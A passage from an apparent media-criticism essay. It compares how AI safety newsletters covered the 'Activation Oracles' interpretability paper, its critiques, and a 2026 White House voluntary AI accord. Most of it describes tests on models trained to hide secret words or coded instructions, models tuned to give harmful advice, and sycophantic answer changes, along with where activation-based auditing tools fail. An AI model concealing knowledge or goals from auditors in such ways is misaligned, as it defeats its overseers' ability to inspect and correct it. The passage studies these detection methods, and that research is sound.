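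Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model received at the start of a conversation, such as an order to act like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the largest group, the oracle had to guess up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations. Researchers can make as many of these as they want from ordinary text, because nobody has to label the answers. Training the oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took ten hours on one high-end chip.

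The main tests involved models with secrets, although none of the examples did. In one test, researchers had trained 20 models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another, a model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle's accuracy was 59% against 52%.

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles match or beat the best competing method on three of four tests. The competing methods include "black-box" methods, which need no access to activations. The best black-box method was to write the beginning of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. This did better than the oracle on one of the three tests with secrets.

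The fourth test used models that had learned to give risky or harmful advice. Oracles averaged two points out of five, about the same as an earlier method. An oracle earned two points for naming the subject of the bad training, such as risky finance, and had to notice that something was wrong with the model to score higher. Most of these models behaved normally outside their narrow subject, so a higher score may not have been possible, but the test gives little evidence that an oracle can recognise a bad goal.

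### About 420 words in the ML Safety Newsletter

Alice Blair covered the paper in January 2026, as the second of three papers in ML Safety Newsletter #18. Her entry is about 420 words long, including captions.

Blair starts with LatentQA, a method that Berkeley researchers developed in late 2024 and that Karvonen and colleagues built on. The Berkeley researchers had trained it only to recover information from a model's written instructions, and Blair explains that this limited its use for finding bad goals in a realistically misaligned system. In a few sentences, she shows why researchers wanted a better method and connects the new work to earlier research as clearly as Shah often did.

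Blair explains less about the method. She doesn't describe how the activations get into the second model, and she leaves the scores to a chart. She also misstates the central result when she writes that oracles "are trained to determine hidden model knowledge", with the secret word as her example. Karvonen and colleagues never trained them on that task. They used it to test whether training on simpler questions would carry over to a model that conceals information. A reader who thinks the oracles were trained on secret words would miss both why the result was surprising and the obvious doubt about how far such training carries over.

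In the one-line summary, she writes that the method detects hidden goals and knowledge "that other methods miss", but further down she says that it performs "competitively" with them. Under "Why This Matters", she concludes that the results suggest auditors can identify "any hidden goals developed in training". That claim is too strong, because the oracle fails to name a secret word 79% of the time.

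Blair adds two sound cautions. Researchers had tried the method only on fairly small models, and they had deliberately planted the bad behaviour and hidden knowledge, so nobody knew whether it would work on a leading model that had become misaligned by accident. She leaves out a third caution, which Karvonen and colleagues give prominently in their discussion. Oracles often give wrong answers, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, they tend to answer even when they have little to go on. Auditors need to know this because they can't tell from an answer alone whether it is right.

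### Eggs, hens and missing information

Other researchers soon ran into the problem that Blair had left out. Arya Jakkli's *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post from a MATS project that Neel Nanda helped supervise, tests the oracles released with the paper on tasks that matter for safety. Most of the experiments used Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

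A language model rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers too vague to be useful. For example, when Qwen was checking a calculation, the oracle would output that Qwen was uncertain about its calculation, which would be true of most arithmetic problems. More specific answers were often made up. When Qwen was working out how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that Qwen was considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens".

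Correct answers were also hard to interpret. An oracle spends much of its training reconstructing nearby text, so it may succeed by recovering the words around an activation. If Qwen has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle describes Qwen as unsure about modular arithmetic, an auditor could have learned as much by reading Qwen's text. Jakkli calls this "text inversion". Karvonen and colleagues had tested for this problem by asking about facts that were in a model's weights but not in the prompt. The oracles for downloadable models got about 14% of these right, compared with about 5% without training.

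Jakkli's most telling experiment keeps the oracle from using the text as a clue. The researchers wrote logic and mathematics problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They had Qwen process the same short, neutral passage, such as "That means we only need to", after each version. Qwen's internal state should have differed, because only one version contained all the facts it needed. Across 54 such passages, the oracle gave the same verdict on both versions 53 times. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

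The oracle did poorly on two more tests. When Qwen was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept predicting the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the right answer was. In the other test, the oracle had to distinguish answers that Qwen had changed to please the user from answers it had not changed. At best, it ranked such pairs correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe reached 77% on the same activations, but the researchers scored it on its training examples, so its lead is probably exaggerated.

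The oracle did better on some tasks. Given four possible reasons for a change of course in Qwen's reasoning, it chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that had only the text. There were 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. More interestingly, when the researchers nudged Qwen's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the nudge before any change appeared in Qwen's text.

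Jakkli suggests that the pirate result may explain the good scores in the original paper. Training a model to keep one secret may leave a strong, constant trace in its activations, much like the nudge, and a normally trained model would have no such trace. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to prevent this in two of their tests by making general conversation 90% of the training mix, though it is still disputed whether that was enough. The criticism does not overturn their measurements, but it makes Blair's conclusion about "any hidden goals" much harder to accept. Jakkli also acknowledges that the researchers may have used the oracles wrongly, and remains hopeful about the general approach.

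Another follow-up, *Activation Oracles Significantly Underperform*, reports that oracles are much less effective when trained on a model that already has the unwanted quirk. Karvonen and colleagues had trained each oracle on a normal model and then used it to examine an altered copy, but an auditor may have no normal version to start from. According to the forum comment *I sort of think of activation oracles as “chain of thought monitoring”*, simple black-box tricks mostly do better in auditing tests, so the case for oracles has to rest on conceptual arguments for now.

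### Where a correction could have appeared

Shah's readers might have expected a digest to return to the subject at this point. The ML Safety Newsletter has had little chance to do so, because it has published only one issue since #18. Its online entry has no note about the criticism either, although a link would have taken only a minute to add. Someone who finds the entry through a search will therefore see only the original verdict.

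The Guardrail started after the paper had come out, and neither it nor Gasteiger's digest would normally list a forum post such as Jakkli's. But a criticism often appears first on a forum and becomes a paper months later, if at all. A digest that covers only papers will therefore tend to report a result before it reports criticism of that result.

The AI Safety Newsletter mostly covers events. None of the year's headlines in the Center for AI Safety's index (2026) mentions activation oracles, though an issue may have mentioned them in its text.

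Researchers in the field learned of the problems anyway. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, published in June 2026, starts from them. It uses a better set of conversational questions and activations from several layers at once, trains the oracle on text the model itself produced, and strengthens the injected signal. In a forum post about the paper, the team called the gains in capability "marginal", though they found the new oracles much more pleasant to use. They also released a set of tests so that others could measure progress.

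ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, lists both the original paper, *Activation Oracles*, and a version of the critique, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. A specialist who follows the conference or LessWrong could connect the two, but someone who reads a digest instead would need its writer to point out the connection.

### A "morally binding" page

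The White House accord raises a different problem for a digest, because readers didn't need one to find it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

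President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but its commitments are voluntary, as CBS News says in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). A company that ignores them may look bad but does not break a law by doing so. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

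On 7 October, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, published the main objection in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026). He argues that the companies remain free to decide how far their own oversight extends. Even an outside auditor can miss the most dangerous work if the client chooses what the auditor sees.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, which answers part of Wheeler's complaint. However, the deadline for hiring the auditors falls before the deadline for the standards they will presumably apply.

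Five of the six signatories of 2026, all but xAI, also appear on the 2023 lists of companies that made similar promises. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), these included testing inside and outside the company before release, protecting against insider threats and sharing information about risks.

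There was also a more recent precedent. In August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies, including the same five, and obtained a voluntary framework under which the government could review their most advanced models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers. The accord at least has a published text that outsiders can hold the companies to.

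### The accord in the AI Safety Newsletter

The AI Safety Newsletter led with the accord on 13 October, two weeks after the signing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, name the six companies, link to the text and call its contents "voluntary commitments". They explain that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is the president's preferred name for AI in general. A newcomer could easily have taken the term to mean systems far more capable than people and concluded that the accord covered only a distant possibility.

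Hiscott and Hendrycks make clear from the start whether the accord binds anyone, and they do not rely on the president's phrase. But their opening does not judge the accord or mention the promises of 2023. After two weeks, subscribers could have got the terms from any news site. A specialist newsletter could add some idea of how useful the terms were, and Wheeler's criticism had been out for six days.

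The AI Safety Newsletter's own back issues had most of the material for such a judgement. The subtitle of #79 listed the decision to keep the August framework private. Two years earlier, #34 had covered how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke their commitment to Britain's AI Safety Institute. All three signed the new accord, so readers would have learned more about its prospects from a sentence linking to #34 than from a list of its provisions.

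Someone who read only research digests would not have expected them to cover the accord, but the two stories are related. Auditors hired by a company need ways to uncover information hidden in its models, and activation oracles are one such tool. The hens' eggs example would matter to anyone relying on such an audit.

### The five jobs side by side

The table puts Blair's whole entry next to the opening of the AI Safety Newsletter's story.

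| Job | ML Safety Newsletter #18 on activation oracles | Opening of Hiscott and Hendrycks on the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Second of three papers | First of three stories |
| Explanation | Clear on the purpose, thin on the method, wrong about the training | Clear on who signed, what "super intelligence" means and that the commitments are voluntary |
| Appraisal | Two sound cautions, but too broad a conclusion | None |
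| Connection | Describes LatentQA and its main limitation | None to the commitments of 2023 |
| Record | Online, without a note on later criticism | Online, with an audio version |

Two cases are far too few to rank the digests, and another reader might score the same entries differently. Blair also had the harder test, because most papers never get a follow-up as thorough as Jakkli's, and mistakes in other digests' entries may have gone unnoticed. The comparison covers only the opening of #83, so a judgement or a reference to 2023 may come later in the story. It also leaves out how Mowshowitz treated either item and whether Gasteiger picked the paper, so their absence from the table does not mean that they passed over anything.

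The two newsletters also have different readers. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for people with no technical background, who can read a one-page accord themselves but are unlikely to remember who promised what in 2023. Leaving out the connection to those earlier promises would hurt these readers more than leaving out a detail of the accord.
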